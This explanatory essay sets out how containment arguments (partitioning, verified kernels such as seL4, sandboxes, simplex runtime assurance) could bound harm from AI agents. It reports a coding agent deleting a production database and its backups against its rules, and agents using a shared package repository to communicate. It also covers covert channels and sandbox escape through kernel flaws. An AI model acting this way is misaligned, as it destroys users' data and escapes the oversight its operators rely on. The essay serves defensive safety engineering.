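# Can containment arguments bound the harm from AI agents whose failure modes are unknown?

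## What is a containment argument, and why would anyone rely on one?

A containment argument is a structured case that the harm from a component stays below a stated bound, even if the component fails in ways nobody has foreseen. Engineers who build aircraft, nuclear plants and industrial control systems use these arguments for components they cannot fully check. The argument covers what the component can reach, what would stop it, and how much damage it could do before then, without claiming that the component works.

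Aircraft brakes are a small example. US rules require that a single failure in an airliner's brake system no more than double the distance the aircraft needs to stop. Because the rules cap the effect of these failures, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on showing that aircraft systems are safe, exempts them from the usual analysis of causes and probabilities. Brakes can fail in too many circumstances for anyone to work out how often each will occur.

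An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a browser, a payment system or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). The model is usually a large language model, which by itself only produces text. Developers wrap it in software, usually called scaffolding, that gives it tools, data and a workflow (Stroud, 2026, *Assurance Cases*). Because scaffolding lets the model act, the model's mistakes become actions too. Stroud cites a case from April 2026 in which a coding agent at the company PocketOS deleted the production database and all its volume-level backups in a single call to another program. When asked to explain, the agent accurately listed the safety rules it had broken.

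It is hard to say why the agent did this, but a backup which that call could not reach would clearly have limited the loss. A containment argument is an attempt to bound the harm by showing what would limit it, without having to explain why the agent would cause it.

### Correct or survivable

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Stroud traces the idea to Lord Cullen's report on the 1988 fire that killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha oil platform. Offshore operators in Britain must now show that they have identified the major hazards and reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Most regulated British industries have since adopted the practice, and some AI developers now write safety cases for their own models. The broader term "assurance case" also covers claims about security or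 reliability.

The case's top-level claim has to be narrow. For AI systems with physical bodies, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that this claim specify the model version, the tasks, the tools, the operating conditions and who holds authority over what. Changing the model version or adding a tool can then require a review of the whole case.

Engineers can argue that a component is safe because it always does what its specification requires. Or they can accept that it will eventually do the wrong thing, and argue that the people and property around it will survive. A containment argument takes the second approach and includes a figure for the damage.

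A containment argument depends on the correctness of the components that enforce the limits, instead of the correctness of the agent. If a payment service enforces a spending cap, the payment service has to work. Engineers use "trusted base" for all the hardware, software and people that must work correctly for the containment to hold. Containment helps because the code that compares a payment with a cap is small enough for a competent reviewer to check, whereas nobody can check a large language model that way.

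### Why testing runs out

The obvious alternative is to test the component until everyone trusts it. That works for modest claims and fails for extreme ones.

If a component fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3,000 trials without a failure support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Supporting a claim of less than one in a billion at the same confidence takes about three billion trials without a failure, or about 4.7 billion if one trial fails.

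Civil aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has roughly a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An airliner also has many critical systems, each of which contributes to the risk.

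In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for the requirement. A system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight has a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. A single copy on a test bench would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before failing. Ten thousand copies running side by side would take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

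Fixing bugs as they turn up does not shorten the wait enough. The faults that cause frequent errors get removed early, leaving many that rarely cause one. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli fitted a standard model of this process to one experimental program and extrapolated. Under the model, the program would meet the aviation target only after 23 bugs had been removed, and the last of these alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

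Littlewood and Strigini also express the limit as a simple formula. If an observer with no prior opinion watches a system run for t₀ hours without failure, the chance that it survives a further t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). The system therefore has even odds of lasting as long again as it already has, so even odds of a billion more hours require a billion hours of observation without failure.

A strong prior belief would shorten the wait, but it needs evidence, and the two authors found the usual kinds weak. One kind is the developer's track record. After n successes in n projects, the estimated chance that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so even ten successes in ten projects leave a 1 in 12 chance that the next one fails. Mathematical proof is stronger evidence, but it covers a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and the real product may differ from that description.

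Redundancy can make failures rarer, but how much rarer depends on how often the redundant programs err together. Butler and Finelli considered three separately written programs that vote on each output, where each program errs once in a million executions. If the errors are independent, two or more programs err together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution per second, that gives a failure probability of about 10⁻⁸ in an hour. Without independence, the hourly probability could be anywhere between zero and about 10⁻². Testing cannot determine the true value, because if the programs failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failures.

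Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stood by the main conclusion with some amendments. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, so the doubt was now about the test equipment and whether the program that marks each result right or wrong is reliable. They also wrote that the limit on what anyone can show depends on the system, the available evidence, and how confident one wants to be. They rejected the idea, common among people who cited them, that they had set a fixed numerical limit.

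A service that ran a million AI agent tasks a day would pass three billion in a little over eight years. Those tasks would be usable as evidence only if someone judged every one harmless, they resembled future tasks, and the developer left the model unchanged throughout. The formula also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use. But a clean record over 30,000 representative tasks does support a more modest claim, that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, and a containment argument can use a rate like that.

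### The dependability perspective

If testing cannot justify very high confidence in a critical part, traditional safety engineers rely on their detailed understanding of how the part works, how it fails, and why it has the properties they need. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody can understand AI components this thoroughly, because their behaviour comes from training on a large but limited set of examples and the result is too opaque.

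The two authors conclude that designers should trust the AI as little as possible and guard it with layers of simpler systems, some of them conventional software that engineers can verify to a high standard. They call this the dependability perspective. They contrast it with a "trustworthiness" perspective, in which designers try to make the AI itself deserve trust through careful training, fine-tuning and internal guardrails.

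Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, go further and call the alignment of opaque models an intractable problem. They want the field to stop pursuing "safe AI" and work on the safe use of AI. The case for guards does not require alignment to be intractable, and that claim understates how much alignment can help. How often a guard fails in practice depends partly on how often the agent tests it. An agent that pushes against its limits once a year gives the guard far fewer chances to fail than one that does so every hour.

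Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge a weakness in their approach. A guard for a self-driving car has to detect other cars, which takes AI, so the guard has some of the opacity it was meant to protect against. For this reason, they treat the two perspectives as ends of a spectrum. They also concede that correct behaviour is hard to specify and to check for general-purpose agents, which may do programming, correspondence or anything else a person does at a computer.

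Containment avoids part of this problem, because a spending cap works without anyone having to judge whether a purchase was wise. But it helps only where designers can define the harm as simply as money spent. It is also unclear how well the approach would work for much more capable agents. In 2025 the two authors regarded human-level AI as remote and wanted to focus on systems only a little more powerful than those of the day. A guard can stay simple as agents become much more capable only if its job also stays simple.

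### The four premises

For example, a company might let an agent buy its office supplies with a browser and a payment card. The card issuer declines any charge that would take the year's total above $10,000, and the company holds $50 million in other accounts. To conclude that there is a limit to what the agent's failures can cost, the company needs four premises.

The *boundary premise* is that the agent can affect the outside only through listed channels, which here are the browser and the card. If the browser is also logged in to the company's bank, the list is incomplete, and the rest of the argument describes a safer system than the real one. Engineers build this kind of boundary in aircraft computers with partitions, which are regions whose software can affect software elsewhere only through permitted channels.

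The *limits premise* is that something checks what passes through those channels against safe limits, and that a safe fallback can take over in time. The issuer checks each charge against the cap, and the fallback is an employee who does the shopping. Control engineers have a well-known design for this, the simplex architecture, in which a verified switch passes control from an unverified controller to a simple trusted one.

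The *independence premise* is that the safeguards do not all fail on the same occasion. The PocketOS backups were a safeguard against losing the database, but one call deleted both the database and the backups. Engineers use the term "common cause" for a single fault or condition that defeats several safeguards at once. The FAA counts any set of failures as one failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* extends the same caution to evidence, because two favourable test results that rest on one assumption are weaker evidence than they seem.

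The *consequence premise* is that the harm possible while every limit holds has a known maximum. The $10,000 cap covers only money spent on the card, so it doesn't set that maximum. An agent could stay under the cap and still commit the company to a ten-year contract through a web form.

Each premise can rest on a worst-case claim or on a statistical one. A worst-case claim holds whatever the component does. A statistical claim holds at a rate that somebody estimated from past or tested behaviour, and it may lapse when the agent, the task or the setting changes. For the office-supplies agent, the two kinds might look like this:

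| Premise | Worst-case claim | Statistical claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary | No route leads from the agent to the company's other accounts | Testers tried 3,000 times to find such a route and failed |
| Limits | The issuer declines every charge above the cap | A reviewer catches 99 of every 100 bad purchases |
| Independence | No single fault can disable both the issuer's check and the reviewer | The check and the reviewer rarely missed the same test case |
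| Consequence | Nothing the agent can do under the cap costs more than $10,000 | No past purchase has cost more than $10,000 to put right |

"Worst-case" refers to what a claim covers, not how confident anyone should be that it is true. For example, the first entry in the table is a worst-case claim, but a forgotten password in a shared folder would make it false.

Aviation rules require both kinds. Under the FAA's fail-safe concept, designers must assume that any single element can fail during any one flight, however unlikely that is, and ensure that the result would not be catastrophic. Each catastrophic condition must also have a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. This second rule covers combinations of failures, which the first does not. The FAA can discount a single failure under the first, worst-case rule if the physics behind it is so implausible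 that nobody expects it ever to happen.

### Expected harm and the largest possible loss

The premises feed into one inequality. Let L be the most harm the agent can do in a year while every limit holds, q the probability of a breach during the year, and M the most harm possible in a year with a breach. A year without a breach costs at most L. A year with one costs at most M, and it comes up with probability q. So:

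expected harm per year ≤ L + q × M

The consequence premise sets L, and the other three premises keep q low. None of the four sets M, which depends on how much could be lost once the limits no longer hold.

For the office-supplies agent, L is $10,000 and M is $50 million. Suppose q is 1 in 10,000. The second term is then $5,000, and the expected harm is at most $15,000 a year. Better safeguards might cut q to one in a million, which would lower that limit to $10,050. In both cases, the largest possible loss is about $50 million.

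These two bounds matter to different people. An insurer that covers 10,000 such companies can plan around the average of $15,000 per company per year, which comes from $100 million a year for harm within the limits plus about one $50 million breach a year. That average is of little use to a single company that would not survive losing $50 million. The insurer can't rely on it alone either if all 10,000 agents run on the same model behind the same card software, because one flaw could open every account in the same year, at a cost of $500 billion. The expected harm would be the same, since one such year in 10,000 also averages $50 million a year.

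The company can lower the largest loss by establishing the boundary and limits premises as worst-case claims with no exceptions, so that q is zero, or by reducing M. For example, if it moves $49 million into an account that releases money only to a director who turns up in person, the largest loss falls to about $1 million and the expected harm to about $10,100. Merely making a breach rarer would not lower the largest loss.

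The value of q also needs evidence. By the 3/n rule, showing a breach rate below 1 in 10,000 a year from experience alone would take 30,000 years of operation without a breach, summed over all deployments. Combining safeguards can take far less testing if they fail independently. Suppose the agent pushes against its limits once a year, and each of two safeguards has a 1 in 100 chance of not acting when needed (engineers call this the probability of failure on demand). Around 300 clean trials are enough to support that figure for one safeguard. If the two fail independently, both fail on 1 occasion in 10,000, so about 600 trials support the same breach rate as 30,000 years of operation. If they fail on the same occasions, q is 1 in 100 and the bound on expected harm rises from $15,000 to $510,000.

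The argument itself may also be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini recommend treating doubt about a claim as a probability separate from the failure rate in the claim. Say the company is 99% confident that q is at most 1 in 10,000, but can't rule out that a breach is certain in the remaining 1%. The overall probability of a breach could then be as high as 1.01%, which puts the bound on expected harm at about $515,000. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% of doubt, so lowering the claimed limit on q would barely reduce the bound.

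## How does partitioning stop a fault from spreading?

Aircraft designers once needed little extra work to establish the boundary premise, because the autopilot, the flight management system and the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, each ran on a separate computer. A bug in the autothrottle could send the autopilot bad data, but it could not overwrite the autopilot's memory or use up its processor time, because the two functions shared no memory or processor.

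That arrangement was expensive. According to Rushby (1999), *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, the major functions of a large airliner used up to 50 processors, all of which added weight and needed power, cooling and maintenance. One faulty processor could ground the aircraft. The separate computers also coordinated badly. Thrust and pitch affect each other, so an autothrottle and an autopilot operating independently kept disrupting each other's control of the aircraft. Manufacturers therefore began running several functions on one shared computer system, a design called integrated modular avionics.

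When components share resources, a fault in one can spread to another. Rushby attributes the loss of the Phobos 1 spacecraft to a keyboard buffer that overflowed into the memory of a critical flight control function. The Clementine spacecraft also failed after faulty software sent garbage over a shared data line and a device on the line interpreted it as a command to fire all the thrusters without limit.

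Sharing can also make every program on the machine more expensive to develop. If a fault in the weather radar software could disable the autopilot, the manufacturer would have to develop the radar software to the autopilot's standard. Partitions remove that need by keeping the fault in the radar software. They are attractive for AI agents because nobody knows how to develop a large language model to that standard.

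### What a partition has to do

Rushby's benchmark is an imaginary system in which each partition has its own processor and devices, and dedicated lines carry all the data between partitions. A shared computer should contain faults as well as that system would.

Nobody can test software on an imaginary system, so Rushby also gives a version of the requirement that developers can use. Software in one partition must behave the same way, and run at the same speed, whatever the software in the other partitions does. Developers can then test the autopilot with the other partitions empty and expect it to behave the same way when they are full. Rushby concedes that this version applies only to partitions that never communicate. Real functions exchange data, so designers have to list the exchanges they intend and rule out all other influence.

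Space partitioning must prevent software in one partition from changing another partition's programs or data, or controlling its devices. Time partitioning must prevent that software from affecting when another partition can use the processor and other shared resources, or how well those resources perform for it.

### Memory, time slots and devices

The usual tool for space partitioning is a memory management unit, a circuit that checks every memory address a program uses against a table of the addresses that program may use. Only the kernel, the core of the operating system, can change the table, because ordinary programs run in a restricted processor mode that blocks the instructions for doing so. If the radar software tries to write to the autopilot's memory, the hardware stops the write and passes control to the kernel whatever the cause, so the designers did not have to foresee why the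 radar software would try.

The simplest way to divide processor time is a fixed schedule that engineers draw up during development. A partition might get 20 milliseconds in every 100. The kernel sets a timer at the start of each turn and takes back the processor when the timer runs out, even if the program is stuck in an endless loop.

Taking the processor back is not always enough. The stuck program may hold a lock on a device the next partition needs. A device may also finish a job for one partition during another's turn and interrupt the processor, taking time from the running partition. Rushby recommends what he calls draconian measures against this. Under a fixed schedule, the kernel should hold back interrupts meant for partitions that aren't running, and no device should move data for them.

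Devices can also break space partitioning, because disk controllers and network cards can often write directly to memory without passing through the memory management unit. A faulty program could instruct one to overwrite another partition. Designers can prevent this by hard-wiring some of the device's address lines to limit where it can write. If several partitions need the same device, a separate management partition can control it, check each request and keep one partition from degrading another's service. On a shared data line, a faulty processor might transmit constantly and disrupt the others' messages. A guardian circuit with its own copy of the schedule can block anything sent outside that processor's slot.

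Partitioning depends on the kernel. *A Formal Model of Partitioning for Integrated Modular Avionics* (Di Vito, 1998) gives three conditions for the kernel: no software can bypass it, no software can tamper with it, and it does so little that developers can assure it to the standard of the most critical function on board. The last condition is the reason to move file systems, network software and most device drivers out of the kernel. If each partition has its own copy of these services, the effects of a bug in one copy stay in that partition.

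### Non-interference

Goguen and Meseguer introduced the mathematical version of Rushby's requirement in computer security, under the name non-interference. One program does not interfere with another if deleting everything the first program did would not change what the second observes.

Let w be the full sequence of instructions that the computer executes, from all partitions. Let P(w, u) be the same sequence without the instructions from partition u. Write w for the state of the machine after w, and O(s, v) for what partition v can observe in state s. Then u does not interfere with v if, for every sequence w:

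O(w, v) = O(P(w, u), v)

Suppose the radar software changes a memory cell to 7 and the autopilot then reads the cell. If the radar's instructions were deleted, the autopilot would read the cell's earlier value instead. The radar interferes with the autopilot because deleting its instructions changes what the autopilot reads.

No one can check every sequence one at a time, because there are infinitely many. Instead, a proof can establish three conditions on single steps, which Rushby lists:

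- If two states look the same to v, the same instruction from v produces the same output in both.
- If two states look the same to v, they still look the same to v after any one instruction runs in both.
- An instruction from u leaves v's view of the state unchanged.

The full sequence and the shortened one start from the same state, so v's views of the two runs start out equal. Each instruction from u appears only in the full sequence and, by the third condition, changes nothing that v can see. The remaining instructions appear in both sequences and, by the second condition, keep v's two views equal. The views are therefore equal at the end, however long the sequence, and by the first condition v's outputs match.

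This claim holds "for every sequence w", including the worst case, so partitioning suits components whose failure modes are unknown. The instructions from u could come from an undiscovered bug, an intruder, or a neural network that nobody understands. The proof doesn't require a list of the ways u might fail or an estimate of how often it will.

Strict non-interference is too strong a requirement for an aircraft, whose functions have to exchange data. Di Vito instead compared the shared computer with a hypothetical set of separate computers that run the same functions and exchange the same data. Sharing must not produce any result that the separate computers could not. His model covers partitioning in space but not in time.

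### What the seL4 proofs cover

The best-known kernel with a proof of this kind is seL4, which has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. In 2009 its developers completed a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code does exactly what its specification describes. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts the effort at 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of code.

The developers went on to prove that the specification enforces isolation, since a correct implementation of a bad specification would be little use. If the system is set up properly, a program running on seL4 cannot change another program's data, block its access to resources or learn its information without authorisation. For some processors, they also proved that the machine code matches the C code, which removes the need to trust the compiler. Heiser notes that these proofs cover only the single-core version of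 the kernel, while most servers have many cores.

According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the kernel's verified code since 2009, though people have found small defects in every class of its unverified code over the same period.

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions the proofs depend on. The hardware must work as the model describes. About 340 lines of low-level code on Arm processors must be correct, as must some 1,200 lines that start the kernel and the code that manages the processor's caches (small, fast memories that hold recently used data). Devices that write directly to memory must be absent or well behaved. The confidentiality proof also does not cover leaks through timing.

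In July 2026, one of these assumptions turned out to be false. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a flaw in cache maintenance that let a program with enough access rights crash the whole system. The flaw was in every earlier version on one family of 32-bit Arm processors. Even the verified configurations had it, because the proofs assumed that cache maintenance was correct. The standard toolkits for building on seL4 do not give programs the rights needed to trigger the crash, which limits the practical danger. The same release fixed a worse flaw in an unverified configuration, where a virtual machine and the program managing it could together run arbitrary code inside the kernel.

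Neither flaw contradicts the proofs, but both limit how much confidence a containment argument can take from the proofs. In the inequality from the previous section, a proof reduces q, the probability of a breach, to the chance that an assumption is false or that someone has set the system up wrongly. That is still a large improvement, because reviewers can concentrate on a short list of possible causes. The next release followed an audit of code outside the proofs, and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* credits the AI company Anthropic with reporting a number of the issues that the release fixed.

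### Covert channels

Stopping information from getting out of a partition is harder. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's program. The problem is how the customer can be sure that the program won't give its owner the data.

Blocking files and messages does not stop a confined program from leaking information. If the owner receives a copy of the customer's bill, the program can encode a few bits in the amount. It can also vary how hard it works the machine, and a second program can read the pattern from changes in its own speed. If the system lets only one program at a time open a certain file, the confined program can hold the file open or leave it closed, and another program can learn which by trying to open it. Lampson used the term "covert channels" for routes that nobody intended to carry information at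 all, such as the load on the machine. Later writers also apply it to signaling through files.

All these tricks rely on a shared resource that one program can change and another can observe. Rushby mentions one example, a file store with limited space. Suppose two partitions share a store with room for 1,000 files, and neither can open the other's files. Every hundredth of a second, the sender either fills the store or leaves one place free. The receiver then tries to create a file, reading failure as 1 and success as 0, and deletes any file it creates. At 100 bits a second, sending a 256-bit encryption key takes 2.6 seconds.

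Interference from other programs does little to prevent the leak. Suppose unrelated programs fill the store at random in a tenth of the time slots, so the receiver misreads one 0 in ten. The sender can repeat each bit five times, and the receiver can read a 0 if any of the five attempts succeeds. The receiver then misreads a 0 only if other programs fill all five slots, which happens once in 100,000 times. Repeating the bits increases the time needed to send the key to 13 seconds.

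The reliable fix is to give each partition a fixed 500 places. This closes the channel, because the receiver's success then depends only on its own files. It also keeps some ordinary faults from spreading, since a partition that fills its half by mistake can no longer stop the other from saving files.

Fixed shares are harder to arrange for a processor cache. A sender can push the receiver's data out of the cache, and the receiver can detect this because its next read takes longer. The kernel can only separate what the processor's design allows it to control. According to Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, work on proving that seL4 prevents such leaks relies entirely on a new contract between hardware and software.

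When designers cannot close a channel, they can limit its capacity, which Lampson suggested as an easier option. Rushby reports that security engineers typically accept less than 10 bits a second. At 10 bits a second, a one-gigabyte database would take 25 years to leak, but its encryption key would take 26 seconds. A capacity limit therefore bounds the harm from theft of large amounts of data but gives almost no protection to short secrets such as keys.

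Lampson also doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. This is a problem for the boundary premise, which requires a complete list of channels. Designers can be much more confident that they have listed every way one partition can change another's data than that they have listed every way it can signal.

Avionics engineers could mostly ignore signalling because a covert channel needs a sender and a receiver that cooperate, and Rushby considered such collusion implausible as a fault. He would even let two partitions share a scratchpad of working memory under some schedules, reasoning that a healthy partition will not read what the other left there. Security engineers would not allow this, because they trust neither partition. *MILS Architecture* (Tverdyshev, Blasum and colleagues, 2013), a report with contributors from Airbus, makes the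 same distinction. It describes the requirements for integrated modular avionics as covering random hardware faults and unintended design errors, but not malicious action.

AI agents fall on the security side of this line even if nobody built them to do harm. Two agents separated by a partition may be copies of one model working on related tasks, so it is plausible that they would cooperate. OpenAI reported in 2026 that its agents had used a shared package repository to communicate.

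### What gets past a perfect partition

A partition that meets Rushby's requirement exactly still lets through whatever its designers chose to permit. A partition that calculates altitude can send the autopilot the wrong altitude without breaking any rule of isolation. Rushby points out that the security models establish only whether one partition can affect another, not what the effect will be. An agent's permitted channels carry its code, emails and payments, so bounding the harm it can do through them requires the limits and consequence premises, which partitioning does not supply.

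Partitioning also depends on the trusted base, and a fault there can defeat every partition at once. Rushby worried about the hardware as well as the kernel. He cites a catalogue of 102 bugs reported in one family of Intel processors by 1995. He also notes that radiation could flip a single bit in a memory management unit and shift one partition's writes into another's memory. Because all the partitions share one kernel, adding more of them does not add independent protection against a flaw in that kernel.

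### Aircraft partitions and agent sandboxes

Developers usually run agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from everything else. Many sandboxes are containers, groups of programs with a restricted view of the machine's files and network. All the containers on a machine share one operating system kernel, usually Linux. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and a program called a hypervisor keeps it separate from other virtual machines. Agents that write code need to install software packages, so a sandbox without open internet access often includes a package mirror, a local server that supplies copies of them.

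These differ from an aircraft partition in ways that matter to the boundary premise:

| | Aircraft partition | Container | Virtual machine | Package mirror |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted base | Processor, small kernel, device managers | Processor, full Linux kernel, container software | Processor, hypervisor, software that manages the machines | The server's software and access rules |
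| Shared services | Few, with fixed shares | Kernel, disk, caches, network | Disk, caches, network | The mirror itself, often for many agents |
| Configuration changes | Rare, with formal review | Often, sometimes for every task | Often, with each new system image | With new packages, accounts or rules |
| What has a proof | Isolation for a few kernels such as seL4; review and testing for most | No proof of isolation for the Linux kernel | Usually nothing; isolation if the hypervisor is a verified seL4 | Usually nothing |

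Heiser puts the typical kernel for safety-critical systems at tens of thousands of lines of code, and mainstream operating systems at tens of millions. At his rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines, 20 million lines would contain 20,000 to 60,000 bugs. Most would be useless to an attacker, and a given machine leaves much of the code unloaded. But Heiser also counts about ten critical Linux exploits a year. The OECD's *AI Tools Uncover Critical Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw that let ordinary users take full control on all major Linux distributions. When containers share a kernel, a flaw in it may also let a program escape its container. AI tools found the flaw the OECD describes, so a sandbox designer should assume that a capable agent inside the sandbox could find others.

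A kernel's small size does not guarantee safety without a proof. Heiser notes that small commercial kernels, including QNX and INTEGRITY, have had critical vulnerabilities. Proving a mainstream kernel correct would take a huge amount of work, because the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. A specification 100 times as long as seL4's would take about 10,000 times the work, or 110,000 person-years at seL4's original rate. Automated provers may reduce that a great deal, but somebody still has to decide what the specification should contain.

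A more practical option is to run Linux on top of a verified kernel such as seL4. On seL4, each virtual machine can have its own manager, so a flaw in one manager does not expose the other machines. Neutrality, a company in the seL4 Foundation, is building a cloud platform called Atoll this way and advertises a mathematical proof of isolation between customers. An agent could then work in an ordinary Linux system, and taking over that system would not give it access to the others.

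Frequent changes would still weaken the argument. On an aircraft, engineers fix the partitions and their permitted channels during development. An agent's sandbox may get a new tool or password every day. If each change had a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening an unlisted route, a sandbox that changed daily would have a 31% chance of getting one within a year, compared with 0.1% for an aircraft system that changed once a year. Tools that generate the access rules from a written description and check the result could lower the risk per change. For some configurations, seL4 has a verified tool of this kind that sets up the permitted channels when the machine starts.

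The package mirror is harder to deal with, because the agent needs it for its work. A verified kernel can guarantee that the agent reaches only the mirror, but it cannot stop the mirror's own software from fetching, storing or passing on things in ways the designers never intended. Splitting the mirror into read-only copies, one for each agent, would remove most of the sharing but cost more to run, as separate computers did on aircraft.

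## How can a simple controller keep an untrusted one safe?

Partitioning cannot stop an autopilot from flying an aircraft into a hill, because its steering commands go through a permitted channel. The limits premise requires something to check those commands and a safe fallback that can take over in time.

The simplex architecture is the best-known way for a simple controller to keep an untrusted one safe. It is a form of runtime assurance, which keeps a system safe by monitoring and overriding an unverified component during operation instead of verifying it beforehand. In the version that *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes, a high-performance, unverified controller normally runs the system. A simpler, verified controller performs less well but can keep the system safe, and a verified switch selects which of the two is in charge.

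Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with sorting. A programmer has a slow sorting program that is proven correct and a fast one that nobody can verify. The fast program may reorder the items in a list but not add, delete or change any. A short routine then checks in one pass that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final output is always correct, and would be even if a person replaced the fast program.

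A steering command often can't be checked for correctness in this way. Sha's solution is to accept any command that leaves the system in a state the simple controller can handle, and reject the rest. He gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is complex and was new with the aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft in conditions where the secondary one is stable.

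The untrusted controller can also be a human. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021).

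### The switching rule and its proof

The switch must happen before the system is about to enter an unsafe state. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

The switch therefore needs to know the recoverable region, which is the set of states from which the trusted controller is proved able to keep the system safe. Call this region R. Let x be the state at a check and Δ the time until the next one. Let Reach(x, Δ) be every state the system could enter during that time, under any commands the hardware can carry out. The untrusted controller keeps control until the next check only if:

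Reach(x, Δ) ⊆ R

Otherwise the trusted controller takes over immediately.

If the system starts in R, it never leaves. Suppose the system is in R at a check. If the untrusted controller keeps control, the rule guarantees that the system stays in R up to and including the next check. If the trusted controller takes over, it keeps the system safe, by the definition of R. Every state the system then passes through is also in R, because the trusted controller can keep the system safe from there by carrying on. Either way, the system is in R at the next check, so the same argument applies to the next interval. Every state in R is safe, so the system is always safe.

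The proof makes no assumption about what the untrusted controller commands, so it supports a worst-case claim, as the non-interference proofs do for partitions.

### A car approaching an obstacle

Suppose a car is moving at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. It can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 8 m/s², and the switch checks it every 0.1 seconds. The trusted controller brakes as hard as it can until the car stops.

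A car with speed v and braking rate b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so the recoverable region is the set of states in which the gap d is at least that long. At 20 m/s with a braking rate of 8 m/s², the car needs 25 metres. Under full braking, the gap and the stopping distance both shrink at v metres per second, so a car that starts in the region stays in it.

The switch must also allow for what the untrusted controller could do before the next check. The worst it can do is accelerate as hard as possible. In 0.1 seconds the car would travel 2.01 metres and reach 20.2 m/s, at which speed it needs another 25.50 metres to stop. The switch must therefore act unless the gap is at least 27.51 metres. For maximum acceleration A and check interval ε, the general condition is:

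d ≥ v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

For mobile robots, *SafeGuardPF* (2016) uses a formally verified version of this condition that adds terms for moving obstacles and corrects for travel in two dimensions. If the obstacle could approach at 5 m/s, it could cover 13.1 metres before the car stopped, so the required gap would rise to 40.6 metres.

The required gap depends heavily on the check interval and the braking rate:

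| Time between checks | Braking rate | Smallest gap at 20 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 s | 8 m/s² | 27.5 m |
| 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 37.8 m |
| 1 s | 8 m/s² | 51.3 m |
| 0.1 s | 6 m/s² | 36.0 m |
| 0.1 s | 4 m/s² | 53.0 m |

A designer who knows the right figures can allow for them by making the switch act earlier, but if the figures are wrong, the car can still crash. If the switch uses the 27.5-metre threshold but the road is wet and the car brakes at only 6 m/s², in the worst case it hits the obstacle at 10.1 m/s, half its speed when it began to brake. If the braking rate is 10% lower than the designer assumed, the car can hit the obstacle at up to 6.4 m/s. If the car brakes as assumed but one check comes after 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1, it can hit at up to 12.8 m/s.

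The threshold also falls as the car slows. At 5 m/s it is only 2.2 metres, so the switch could return control to the untrusted controller and let it approach the obstacle slowly. Switching back too soon can make control flip back and forth, which Hobbs and colleagues warn may wear out the machinery. In *SOTER*, Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) address this by returning control only once the system is in a smaller, safer region. They tested their framework on a surveillance drone whose off-the-shelf flight controller was fast but sometimes overshot its turns and hit obstacles. This controller worked well for most of each mission, so leaving the trusted controller in charge after every intervention would have slowed the drone a lot.

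### Checking the proof by machine

A proof by hand may contain mistakes, especially when it mixes continuous motion with a computer that checks only at intervals. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, put the simplex architecture into PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The team, at NASA's Langley Research Center, proved a general rule that reduces the safety of the whole system to three statements:

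- The system starts in a safe state, and either the monitor is satisfied or the trusted controller could take over successfully.
- While the untrusted controller runs under the monitor, the system stays safe, and if the monitor's condition fails, the trusted controller can still take over successfully.
- Once the trusted controller takes over from such a state, it keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

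If an engineer proves these statements for a particular system, the general rule implies that the whole system is safe. The engineer doesn't need to know how the untrusted controller works. In NASA's example, a vehicle must stop before a line near a wall. The only assumption about the untrusted controller is that it accelerates the vehicle at no more than A, which is also the rate at which the vehicle brakes.

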